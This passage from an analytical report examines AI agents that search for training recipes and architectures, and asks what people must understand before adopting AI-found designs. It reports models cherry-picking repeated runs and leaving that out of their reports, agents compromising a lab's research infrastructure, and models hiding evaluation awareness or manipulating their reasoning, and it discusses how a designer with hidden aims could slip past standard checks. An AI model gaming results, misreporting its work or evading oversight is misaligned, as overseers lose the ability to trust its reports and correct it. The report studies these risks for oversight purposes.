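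The recipe behind it combines many small parts, and the agents took the important ones from people. One is Contra-Muon, which a contestant called nilin had posted publicly. Anthropic's model found it only because the staff had restarted the agent, which then downloaded the latest public submissions. In a separate search, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and none of the resulting ideas improved on the baseline.

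The agents were better at adding parts than at removing them. Because they had judged changes by score alone, their record-setting recipe included some harmful parts. It improved by about 20 steps when Prime Intellect had the agents remove parts one at a time and readjust some settings. The agents also sometimes rejected a new optimizer before tuning its learning rate, so their failed experiments are weak evidence that an idea doesn't work. People intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

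Three months later the company repeated the test with newer models and no internet access. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts, some lasting more than a week. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while humans had by then claimed a record of 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 82 percent of the gap. No attempt produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models found much the same ideas. Those ideas resemble published ones that could have been in the models' training data, so the lack of internet access does not show that the models discovered them independently.

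These results rest on better evidence than the early autoresearch log. A new record needed an average loss below 3.27859 over eight runs with fixed seeds. A recipe that only just reaches 3.28 would pass that test by luck about one time in a thousand. In 62 of roughly 100 agent runs, the agents measured the random variation themselves instead of trusting the figure in their instructions. In 42 runs they also noticed that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

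Prime Intellect attributes much of the gap between the best and worst models to how they handled such evidence. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or after a crash that their own code had caused. Stronger ones repeated borderline results with three seeds and retested old components whenever the recipe changed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, deleted two components that had produced an earlier record, after a new normalization step made them useless.

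The tests that the leading labs have disclosed involve smaller experiments. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's internal evaluation has a model optimize training on ordinary processors, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes using a single graphics processor for less than a day.

### New recipes and architectures

Optimizer contests leave most of a training recipe fixed. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents change nearly the whole recipe, dividing it among specialists for architecture, optimization, data and other parts. Every agent could read the results of earlier trials, including crashes. The researchers did not choose, edit or repair anything during the search.

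| Task | Trials | Kept | Start | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model under a size limit, bits per byte | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 |
| Nanochat with 12 layers, score on a set of language tests | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 |
| Image network on CIFAR-10, seconds to reach 96% accuracy | 97 | 4 | 26.36 | 25.15 |

An important part of the jump on nanochat came from speed rather than a discovery about language models. An agent noticed that the banded attention layers were using a slow routine. It switched every layer to full attention, which could use a fast one, and later trials used the saved time to train on more text. The reason for the gain is clear, but the switch would probably save little or no time on hardware that already has a fast routine for banded attention.

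In the first task, the 36 changes that were kept lowered the score by only 0.0088 in total, an average of about 0.00024 each. Telling which ones matter would take many repeated runs. But the search was more than random guessing, since over 200 trials the specialists found 16 improvements when they could read earlier results and only 3 when they could not. Ning and colleagues say that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the Transformer.

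Training data may be the most important choice in a recipe, and agents have started searching for better data too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave an agent 11,000 processor-hours to choose the mix of training data for a model that handles text and images. The average test score rose from 58.8 to 62.8 percent. The company's researchers had used over 200,000 processor-hours on the comparisons and improvements that led to the earlier mix. The agent also ran experiments to challenge the researchers' conclusions and found flaws in the tests. Anyone can read the resulting list of datasets and proportions, but it does not explain why those proportions work.

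Other agents have designed architectures. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces two systems. In one, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents arranged basic building blocks such as attention and Mamba, a layer that carries a running summary of the text. The agents tested candidates with a few million parameters for 24 hours, and the researchers then scaled the best designs to between 350 million and 3 billion parameters.

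The search produced 14 architectures. With a billion parameters, they consistently outperformed Meta's Llama 3.2 design. The best Transformer improved accuracy on downstream tasks by 2.4 percent, and the best mixture of Transformer and Mamba layers improved it by 3.8 percent. Testing the designs at larger sizes is a useful check, because many human modifications had failed to transfer. However, the search chose each arrangement by its score, which doesn't explain why one order of layers works better than another.

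AIRA-Design asked agents to write new attention mechanisms and training code. On two tests with long inputs, the agents' mechanisms came within 2.3 and 2.6 percent of the best human results. On Karpathy's task, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, slightly better than the published best (lower is better). An autoresearch session had already reached 0.9697, so the lead over that session was only about 0.002.

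### Programs written into a network

The least familiar designs come from doubleAI, a company that builds AI agents. The company's post *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a training run. The agent reads the network's internal values, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and writes a short program to deal with it. The program becomes a new layer, which the company calls a code layer. Gradient descent continues to train the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer.

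The agent decides where a layer is needed using a measure it devised itself while working on nanochat. doubleAI calls this the phantom gradient and says it measures "unmet demands", meaning places where the network could benefit from something it doesn't have. An ordinary gradient gives the effect of changing existing weights, so it cannot directly indicate a new operation to add.

One of the agent's layers lets a language model correct itself as it reads. When the model predicts the next word, the text so far already shows whether its earlier predictions were right. The layer calculates what change to its internal values would have reduced the recent errors, and adjusts them accordingly. This is a small gradient calculation inside a single pass through the network, which ordinary layers don't do. The company calls such designs "alien", although people can still read the code.

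doubleAI reports its clearest gain on CLRS-Text, a collection of problems that require classical algorithms. A Transformer trained in the usual way did well on the input sizes it had seen but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. With code layers, accuracy on the in-between sizes rose from 33 to 79 percent. In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent on itself. It added a layer that reads its own internal values, and its score on two mathematics competitions from 2026 rose from 64 to 71 percent. Such competitions have few problems, so the weight of that result depends on how many attempts the average covers.

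The company's general explanation for the CLRS-Text result is that gradient descent often finds shortcuts that only work on the training data, while a program applies the same rule to inputs of any size. If a code layer carries out part of the required algorithm, it should improve results on unfamiliar sizes. The comparison with longer training also rules out the possibility that the network just needed more training.

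doubleAI ran a further comparison between layers added during training and the same layers present from the start, and found that the timing matters. This is a real test of one part of the account, because the program stays the same and only the time of its arrival changes. But neither comparison shows that the phantom gradient finds the right places. To test that, researchers could put the same layers where the measure is low, or give the agent a scrambled version of it. If the gains stayed the same, the measure would not be the reason for them. The company describes the results as early and the tools as immature.

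The table sorts some of these finds by what people know about them.

| Find | Description | Evidence | Scope | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention multiplier | One number | Part of a set that sped up a larger model | Networks that normalize queries and keys | Follows from a known principle |
| Regularized value embeddings | One setting | Part of the same set | Networks with such tables | Plausible from known principles |
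| Seed 137 | One number | Did not repeat | None | Chance |
| Full attention in nanochat | A small code change | Higher score from an outside evaluator | Probably limited to some hardware and software | Faster steps leave time for more text |
| Optimizer recipe with 2,930 steps | A list of known parts | Repeated runs | One small model | Inherits the open questions about Muon |
| AIRA architectures | An arrangement of known layers | Better than Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters | Up to 3 billion parameters | Selected by score |
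| Code layers | Short, unfamiliar programs | The company's own results | A few experiments | A general reason, with one part tested |

### Explanations that AI systems write

Agents can also supply the missing reasons by writing fluent accounts of their work when asked. Epoch AI, a research group, examined such accounts in InnovationEval, a test of whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

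The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen it. Each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 processor-hours, but no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But it made training slower, and when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

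The agents' reports gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical runs and used the best scores. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten repeats will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if nothing has improved. The models' working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

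Both reports also explained in detail how the new methods worked, but the mechanisms they described did very little, and a reader would have had to repeat the experiments to discover this. Internal covariate shift was at least an explanation of a real improvement. The reports barely mentioned the earlier work that the methods relied on.

Newer models did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably seen in training, but its report did not mention SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, abandoned it after several bad results, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Even models that remembered the paper or received its text did worse than the original method. This suggests that implementing ideas was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

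InnovationEval has so far used a single paper, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have. Further measurements may not settle the matter quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, find that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

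### Keeping score of hypotheses

An explanation is easier to trust if the AI system had to state it before an experiment and revise it afterwards. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in HypoExplore, a system that designs image networks. Every design has to test a stated hypothesis about what kind of mechanism will improve performance. The system accepts a new hypothesis only if it is specific and can be refuted.

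After each experiment, separate agents study the accuracy, the misclassified images and the differences from the previous design. Another agent combines their reports and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis or contradicts it, and how strongly, on a scale w from 0 to 1. The system's confidence c in each hypothesis starts at 0.5 and changes as follows:

c ← c + ηw(1 − c), if the evidence supports it

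c ← c − ηwc, if the evidence contradicts it

The constant η sets how fast confidence changes. With η = 0.5, supporting evidence of strength 0.8 raises the confidence from 0.5 to 0.7, and contradicting evidence of the same strength then lowers it to 0.42. In the opposite order, the same two results lower the confidence to 0.3 and then raise it to 0.58. The confidence therefore depends more on recent results and is not a probability in the usual sense. When the system chooses which promising hypothesis to test again, it uses separate totals of supporting and contradicting evidence, which don't depend on the order.

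HypoExplore started from a network with 18.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and arrived at one with 94.1 percent, which is good for such a small network but far from a record. Two other results are more relevant to whether it can explain why its designs work. Its confidence scores predicted outcomes better as evidence accumulated, and principles learned in one family of designs also helped in others. Both would be unlikely if the explanations were made up after the fact.

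These hypotheses are still not tested explanations of how the designs work. The system compares a new design with its predecessor and attributes the change in accuracy to particular modifications. If the two designs differ in several ways, the comparison can't show which difference mattered, and a language model judges how strong the evidence is. A hypothesis that keeps predicting higher accuracy may identify a useful component without explaining why it helps.

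### Agents that test a cause directly

Some agents in Prime Intellect's August study did test a suspected cause by changing it. Kimi K3 tried an optimizer called SOAP, which applies Adam's method in a rotated coordinate system and periodically updates the rotation. The loss ended at 4.79, compared with 3.31 for Muon. K3 then reproduced the failure on a tiny problem with a known answer and found that the optimizer's steps were almost perpendicular to the gradient, so they made hardly any progress.

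K3 flagged the running average of squared gradients, v, as a possible source of the problem. Its code rotated v into the new coordinates the same way it rotated the average gradient, but squared gradients don't transform that way. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn the gradient (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), whose squares are (0.5, 0.5). The squares of the original gradient are also (1, 0), so rotating them directly gives (0.71, −0.71), which is impossible because a square can't be negative.

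When K3 instead rebuilt v after each rotation, the steps on the small problem pointed much closer to the gradient, and the loss in the real training run fell from 4.79 to 3.57. Changing the supposed cause had the predicted effect in both places. The early explanation of batch normalization lacked this kind of evidence. But K3 had explained a mistake in its own code rather than a new method, and it dropped SOAP because Muon was still better.

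Muon makes the singular values of its update roughly equal, and in another run K3 tried to make them more nearly equal. The usual formula leaves them between 0.68 and 1.13 after six rounds, and K3 calculated new coefficients that brought them all between 0.98 and 1. If equal values were the source of Muon's advantage, the new version should have trained better, but its loss was slightly higher, at 3.289 compared with 3.287. GPT-5.6 Sol tried two other theoretically cleaner versions, and both also did worse, one by 0.016.

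The contest's margin for luck implies that runs with different seeds typically vary by about 0.0013, so K3's difference of 0.002 is weak evidence that more equal values do harm. The difference fits the finding by Shumaylov and colleagues that Muon doesn't need exactly equal values, but Khona and colleagues got a slightly lower loss with an exact calculation in a model more than 200 times as large.

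## Do AI-found designs differ from human tricks in kind or in degree?

If AI-found designs differ from human tricks only in degree, AI systems find the same sort of thing as people do, but faster and in greater numbers, so the checks that exposed weak human tricks would still work if people ran enough of them. If the designs differ in kind, some of those checks would fail however often people ran them. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automated research brings "qualitatively different" risks, but the paper is about AI research as a whole and covers only part of the comparison with human tricks. Arguments below without a named source are this report's own analysis.

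### How much research AI does at the labs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents thus accounted for about three quarters of total working time (3.1/4.1), up from under half before June. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, which can include hours that produce nothing useful, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as three days of research output per human day. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though available computing power had grown too.

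*When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

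Both companies say that people still choose the direction. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what agents write. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. None of these figures measures how many changes to training recipes an AI system both proposed and selected. A method that a researcher invents is still a human trick even if an agent writes all of its code.

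### Whether people can read the design

So far, people can read nearly all AI-found designs. The attention multiplier in nanochat is a single number, and even doubleAI's "alien" code layers are short programs. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, including in how easily another engineer can understand it and build on it.

Agents also leave a fuller record than people do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that logs and written reasoning can make automated work easier to audit than the same work by people. For example, we can look up the failed attempts that came before batch normalization in 2015 only if Ioffe and Szegedy kept notes.

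But an audit takes time, and the records can be enormous. Lermen imagines 10,000 agents each writing 1,000 tokens a second, or almost a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average fewer than 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as these people could read. Lermen projects that the ratio will reach a million by 2030 if AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months.

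Nobody has to read all that to understand a training method, though. If a lab adopted 300 AI-found changes a year and each took 50 lines of code, one person could read all 15,000 lines in a few weeks. The volume matters for finding out how the agents chose those 300 changes and what they left out of their reports. At Lermen's scale, people could do that only with the help of other AI systems.

People can therefore still understand the description of a method, just as they could with human tricks, though Chan and colleagues warn that automated research might use new mathematics that people struggle to follow. Lermen suggests that an automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt one of the existing methods that let a model reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Engineers could read the code for such a method, but they could no longer read the reasoning of the model they trained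 with it.

### Whether anyone had a reason for trying it

A wrong explanation can still be useful. Santurkar and colleagues tested the claim that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, and people learned something about the method from the test. An agent that keeps whatever lowers the loss makes no claim to test. If asked for a reason afterwards, it may give one that has little to do with the gain, as both agents did in Epoch AI's first InnovationEval tests.

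Human inventors, too, have often given no reason for their design choices. Szegedy and colleagues didn't explain why residual branches should be scaled by 0.1 to 0.3, and "Attention Is All You Need" gives no reason for using 4,000 warmup steps. Shazeer attributed the success of gated layers to "divine benevolence". By contrast, the HypoExplore system has to state a hypothesis before each experiment.

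Who decides what to look for may matter more. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) distinguishes AI systems that carry out tasks toward a given goal from systems that help set the goals of research. Karpathy's agent got its goal from a text file. But AI systems are also getting better at choosing what to try. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what to do next. Another model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen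 badly, these results are weak evidence about who has better judgement overall.

A system that picks good ideas but cannot justify them would resemble an experienced researcher with a hunch, except that the researcher can take responsibility for the choice. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), most publishers do not accept AI tools as authors because the tools cannot take responsibility for the work. A person therefore has to take responsibility for it.

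Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks people are giving up that role. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, which the Indian news outlet Andhrajyothy covered on 15 September 2026, he writes that people are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of research that models drive. This is one insider's impression, without measurements. An unnamed Anthropic employee has described something similar, saying that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

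People were already using deep learning tricks without knowing why they worked, so in this respect AI-found designs differ from human tricks in degree. Having no one responsible for a design would be newer, but a lab can prevent that by making a named person answerable for each change it adopts.

### How many candidates were tried

The more changes someone tries, the better the luckiest one will look. Suppose that none of n candidates has any real effect and that their scores vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The expected score of the best one is

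∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single score falls below x. The result is 1.9 for 20 candidates and 3.1 for 700. If scores on some benchmark vary by half a point between runs, a researcher who tries 20 useless ideas can expect the best to look 0.9 points better than average. An agent that tries 700 can expect 1.6 points.

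The lab can correct this by training the winner and the original recipe again, say eight times each, with seeds that the search never used. Luck in the new runs is independent of luck in the first, so the expected lead of a useless change drops from 3.1 to zero. The measured lead will still vary, with a standard deviation of √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5, but a false lead of 3.1 would be more than six times that. The lab should retest only a few finalists this way. If it trained all 700 candidates eight times and picked the best average, luck would again produce a lead, this time of 3.1/√8, or about 1.1.

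Repeating a run with new random seeds can't expose every misleading gain. A change may help only small models, or only on the held-out text that the search used hundreds of times to measure the loss. Such a gain would reappear with every new seed, but tests on fresh text and larger models can expose it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on agents that studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open safety problem. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, but their method did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in production.

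A wide search can also find a better design, an advantage that the calculation for useless candidates leaves out. Suppose the candidates' true effects vary as much as the noise. On average, half of any measured lead is then real. The best of 20 candidates will look 2.6 standard deviations of noise better than average and really be 1.3 better, while the best of 700 will look 4.4 better and really be 2.2 better. The wider search exaggerates the gain by a larger amount, but the real gain is also larger. Selsam expects AI research to benefit from this kind of search, an "extraordinarily diverse set of approaches at small scale", and expects most gains on the field's chosen measures to keep producing more capable models.

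Human researchers also search widely, but no one counts their attempts. Thousands of them try ideas and mostly publish the ones that worked, which helps explain why so few published changes to the Transformer survived retesting. An AI agent's log can record the exact number of attempts. If the log is complete, it is easier to correct for that number than it was for human tricks.

### How fast designs are adopted

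The number of methods in use that nobody has explained depends on how fast people adopt them and how long each explanation takes:

unexplained methods = methods adopted per year × years until each is explained

Similarly, if 30 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays for 20 minutes, the shop has 10 customers inside on average. The following rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

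| Methods adopted per year | Delay before an explanation | Unexplained methods in use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 years | 12 |
| 300 | 4 years | 1,200 |
| 300 | 15 days | 12 |

With 300 new methods a year, keeping the backlog at 12 would require a delay of 12/300 of a year, or about 15 days. The shortest delay among the well-known human tricks with a tested mechanism was three years.

This calculation should include only changes that had no known explanation when they were found. It should exclude the attention multiplier, for example, because people could explain it as soon as they saw it. If only a tenth of the 300 changes lacked a known reason, the backlog after a four-year delay would be 120. But the formula also assumes that every method eventually gets an explanation. Methods that never get one accumulate in the backlog for as long as they stay in use.

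This backlog is part of what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight that is needed and the oversight that people achieve. In their sense, oversight means that people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for instance by checking an agent's results for errors.

Automation can widen the gap in two ways. Agents produce more experiments and decisions to review, and each decision may have larger consequences. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and companies may employ fewer researchers. Chan and colleagues also describe how automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine work, supplying better tools for checking and eventually making fewer mistakes than people do. They compare this to high-level programming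 languages, which let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended.

People may not check a design even when they can. Chan and colleagues note that a company may skip reviews to save time or money. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process after its first few results turn out fine. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes, and it has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on its website.

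Lermen sees a difference in kind in the way automated research feeds on itself. If C is an AI system's research ability and its rate of improvement is proportional to C, then

dC/dt = kC

and C grows exponentially. Computing power has grown exponentially for a long time, Lermen writes, but human researchers have not become smarter or faster along with it.

Human tricks have also sped up further research. Adding only batch normalization let Inception reach the same accuracy in fewer than half as many training steps, so its users could run more experiments in the same time. They still had to interpret those experiments, whereas a better AI system might also be better at interpreting them. It is uncertain whether this is already happening. Selsam says that AI has sped up coding dramatically but sees no clear trend yet in designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments, deciding what to scale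 up or waiting for large runs to finish. For now, the faster pace is a difference of degree, though possibly a very large one.

### Could AI shorten the delay?

Experiments were not the main cause of the delay in explaining human tricks. The noise test of batch normalization took few resources to run, but nobody published it until three years after the method was introduced. Agents could run such tests as soon as a lab adopts a method.

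Testing causes this way would take a modest amount of compute for small models. To test one supposed cause, an agent could train a network with and without the method, and in each case with and without disturbing the cause. Eight seeds for each of the four versions makes 32 runs. Karpathy's agent completed about 350 short runs a day, so it could finish a test of this size in around two hours and do 300 such tests in a month. These numbers are also illustrative and assume only one possible cause per method, but based on them, a delay of 15 days does not seem absurd.

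AI systems can also help with the mathematics. Scientific American describes how a researcher named Ragavan had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work on an open problem in two-hour stretches, redirecting it when necessary. After several rounds it produced a proof and a rough draft, which Ragavan cleaned up and reorganized. Two other researchers, Ananth and Sahai, used the same underlying model in a system built to propose and criticize solutions, and the system supplied the main ideas of their proof. Selsam thinks mathematics at the level of the Millennium Prize problems could now help with statistics and optimization, the fields a theory of training draws on most.

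Even after theorems about warmup existed, researchers still had to check whether real networks meet their assumptions, so proofs were not the main thing missing. An agent that can prove a theorem in an afternoon does not remove the need for this check, because the theorem may be about a network that nobody uses.

An agent that tests many explanations can mistake luck for evidence, just as it can when it tests many designs. If it tests 20 false explanations and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one will probably pass. The agent should have to run new experiments to confirm any explanation that passes.

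Several results would show that AI really is shortening the delay for training methods:

- An agent explains a method whose mechanism people worked out only after the agent's training data ended, and arrives at the same account without having seen it.
- Agents write down, before any experiment, how much a method's benefit will change when someone disturbs the supposed cause. Independent researchers then run the experiments, and the predictions beat those from a plausible rival explanation.
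- An explanation predicts a failure that nobody has seen yet, such as the model size at which a method stops working.
- In a public contest such as the NanoGPT speedrun, the time from a new record to a tested explanation of it falls from one year to the next.

Gated layers would be a good test case, because people have used them for six years without knowing why they help. A convincing explanation would have to predict which networks benefit from a gate and which do just as well without one, like some that Zhao and colleagues trained. The most careful causal test in Prime Intellect's study was Kimi K3's work on SOAP, which explained a bug in the agent's own code. This work shows that an agent can carry out the steps needed to explain a result, but not yet that it can explain a new method faster than people would.

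### How many small changes interact

Batch normalization was easy to study because its effect was large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of size d when runs vary with standard deviation σ, a researcher needs about

16 · (σ/d)²

runs with the change and as many without it. An improvement twice as large as the noise takes 4 runs of each version, while one a fifth as large takes 400. Agents keep many changes of the second sort. In the search by Ning and colleagues, 36 changes together lowered the score by less than one percent. It would cost far more to confirm each of these changes than it cost to find them, and explaining them would cost more still.

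The changes also depend on one another, because an agent tests each new one on top of those it has already kept. Suppose change A lowers the loss by 0.02. With A in place, change B lowers it by another 0.01, but without A, B raises it by 0.01. An agent that tries A first will keep both. Anyone who copies only B into a different recipe ends up with a worse model. A recipe with 20 changes has 190 pairs that could interact like this, and 1,140 groups of three.

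Human recipes have the same problem, which critics of intellectual debt have described at length. An agent may be better than a person at finding which parts of a recipe matter, since it doesn't tire of removing them one at a time. When Prime Intellect had its agents do this, their recipe improved.

A lab could also explain small changes in groups, since many of them may act through the same few quantities, such as the size of the updates or the curvature of the loss. If 30 changes all reduce early curvature, one experiment that holds curvature fixed could test a single explanation for all of them. Nobody knows whether the changes in AI-found recipes can be grouped this way. If they can't, people may be able to explain what a recipe's main parts do but not the last few percent of its performance, which is already true of many recipes that people wrote.

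### Who outside the lab can check

People other than the inventors did the decisive work on every well-known human trick whose mechanism has been tested. They could do this because the inventors had published their methods and a university could afford the experiments. If an AI-found design stays inside a company, outsiders can't test it in the same way.

This problem comes from secrecy more than from AI. A company can also keep quiet about a trick that a person found, and Karpathy put his agent's code and results online. Outsiders can now use their own agents to repeat small experiments more cheaply, but they still can't repeat a training run that costs many millions of dollars, whether a person or an AI designed the recipe.

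Outside access to the labs is growing slowly. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argue that safety staff depend on close work with outside experts. OpenAI had fired all three the week before, and they say how it fired them has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

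Assessors looking for dangerous behavior may never ask why a learning-rate schedule works. But finding out would require much the same access as their own checks, including the experiment logs and enough computing power to repeat the important runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share sensitive measurements only with auditors or key officials. That would protect trade secrets, but it would leave only a handful of people able to critique the designs, compared with the hundreds who could critique batch normalization.

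### Whether the designer could have aims of its own

Human inventors also want their methods to succeed, and some have exaggerated or fabricated results. Other researchers, who often want to prove them wrong, then check the work. But when a lab uses copies of one AI model to design a method, review the code and write the report, any bias in the model is likely to affect all three.

Selsam writes that models "spontaneously develop unintended goals as a consequence of training", and fears that they may soon bias their advice about how to align future models, if they don't already. Some evidence supports the general worry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations. In July 2026 the company also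 discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

None of this shows that an AI system has ever chosen a training method to serve a hidden purpose. Even the misleading reports in InnovationEval may have come partly from confusion. The type of design also limits how far it could serve a hidden purpose. An attention multiplier leaves very little room for one because it is a single number with a well-understood effect, while a choice of millions of training examples leaves a great deal.

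The usual checks could still fail if an AI designer had aims of its own. Researchers repeat runs with new random seeds to rule out luck, and test on larger models in case the original tests were too narrow. Both checks work because ordinary errors don't depend on how people look for them. But an AI with its own aims could favor a method that raises the score and also changes something nobody measures. Repeated runs would confirm the gain without revealing the other change. Human tricks have had unmeasured side effects too, and researchers were still reporting privacy problems with batch normalization eleven years after its invention. But nobody had designed those side effects to escape the tests that people were likely to run.

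Reading the system's reasoning would help, but that is becoming less reliable. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without any. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Lermen cites measurements of Mythos Preview's internal activity that suggested it was aware of being evaluated in 29 percent of test transcripts, but it said so in only about 1 percent. Selsam concludes that future evidence of good behavior may deserve less trust than current evidence.

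Good evidence that aspirin was safe and effective was enough to justify using it before anyone knew how it worked. The same reasoning applies to a training method whose designer had no reason to hide anything. If the designer might have had a reason, a higher score is not enough, and people also need an independent way to find out what else the method changes. That would make AI-found designs different in kind from human tricks, but only if AI systems have aims they would hide and can act on them through the methods they design.

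The other differences would then matter more, because a hidden effect is harder to notice among 1,200 unexplained methods than among 12, and harder still if only four outside organizations can examine them.

| Dimension | Difference from human tricks | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable design | Little so far | Methods that rest on mathematics or data that people cannot follow |
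| Reason for trying it | Degree | AI systems setting research goals with no person answerable for them |
| Number of candidates | Degree, and easier to correct with a full log | Logs that leave out failed or repeated runs |
| Speed of adoption | Degree, possibly very large | Tested explanations that arrive within weeks, which would shrink it |
| Interacting changes | Degree | Recipes whose gains cannot be traced even to groups of changes |
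| Outside checks | Depends on secrecy more than on AI | Wide outside access, or none |
| Aims of the designer | Potentially in kind | A reliable way to detect such aims, or proof that one has shaped a method |

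## What should people have to understand before an AI-found design is used?

When an agent finds a better training recipe, a lab has to decide what its staff must know before they train a large model with it. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and for what purpose. For example, an engineer who copies a learning-rate schedule mainly needs to know where it stops working, while someone investigating a failed run may need to know why it works.

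A lab or a regulator could make at least six demands, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- A reproducible description: other people can rebuild the design from the written account.
- Ablations on fresh runs: the recipe does better with the design than without it, on random seeds that played no part in choosing it.
- A tested scope: the developers say where the design should work and have tried it near those limits.
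- A responsible person who can explain the design without help from an AI system.
- A tested mechanism: someone has proposed why the design works and has correctly predicted what happens when an experiment disturbs the supposed cause.
- A full theory: people can calculate the design's effect on a new network from its architecture, data and settings.

### How the human tricks would have done

The table applies these demands to batch normalization, residual scaling and warmup, using only what people knew when the papers appeared. Warmup has two columns because two groups published it in the same month with very different evidence. Several entries are judgement calls.

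| Demand | Batch normalization, 2015 | Residual scaling, 2016 | Warmup for large batches, 2017 | Warmup for Transformers, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible description | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
| Ablations on fresh runs | In part | No | Yes | No |
| Tested scope | In part | In part | Yes, for batch size | No |
| Person who can explain it | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Tested mechanism | No | No | No | No |
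| Full theory | No | No | No | No |

Ioffe and Szegedy described every step of batch normalization and compared Inception with and without it, but they reported only one training curve for each network. Luck could explain the gain of half a percentage point in accuracy, but it probably did not halve the number of training steps. They said they had not tried recurrent networks. However, they wrote that the method works with any batch size above one, though their experiments used batches of 32 and 60. Wu and Johnson later found much higher errors with very small batches.

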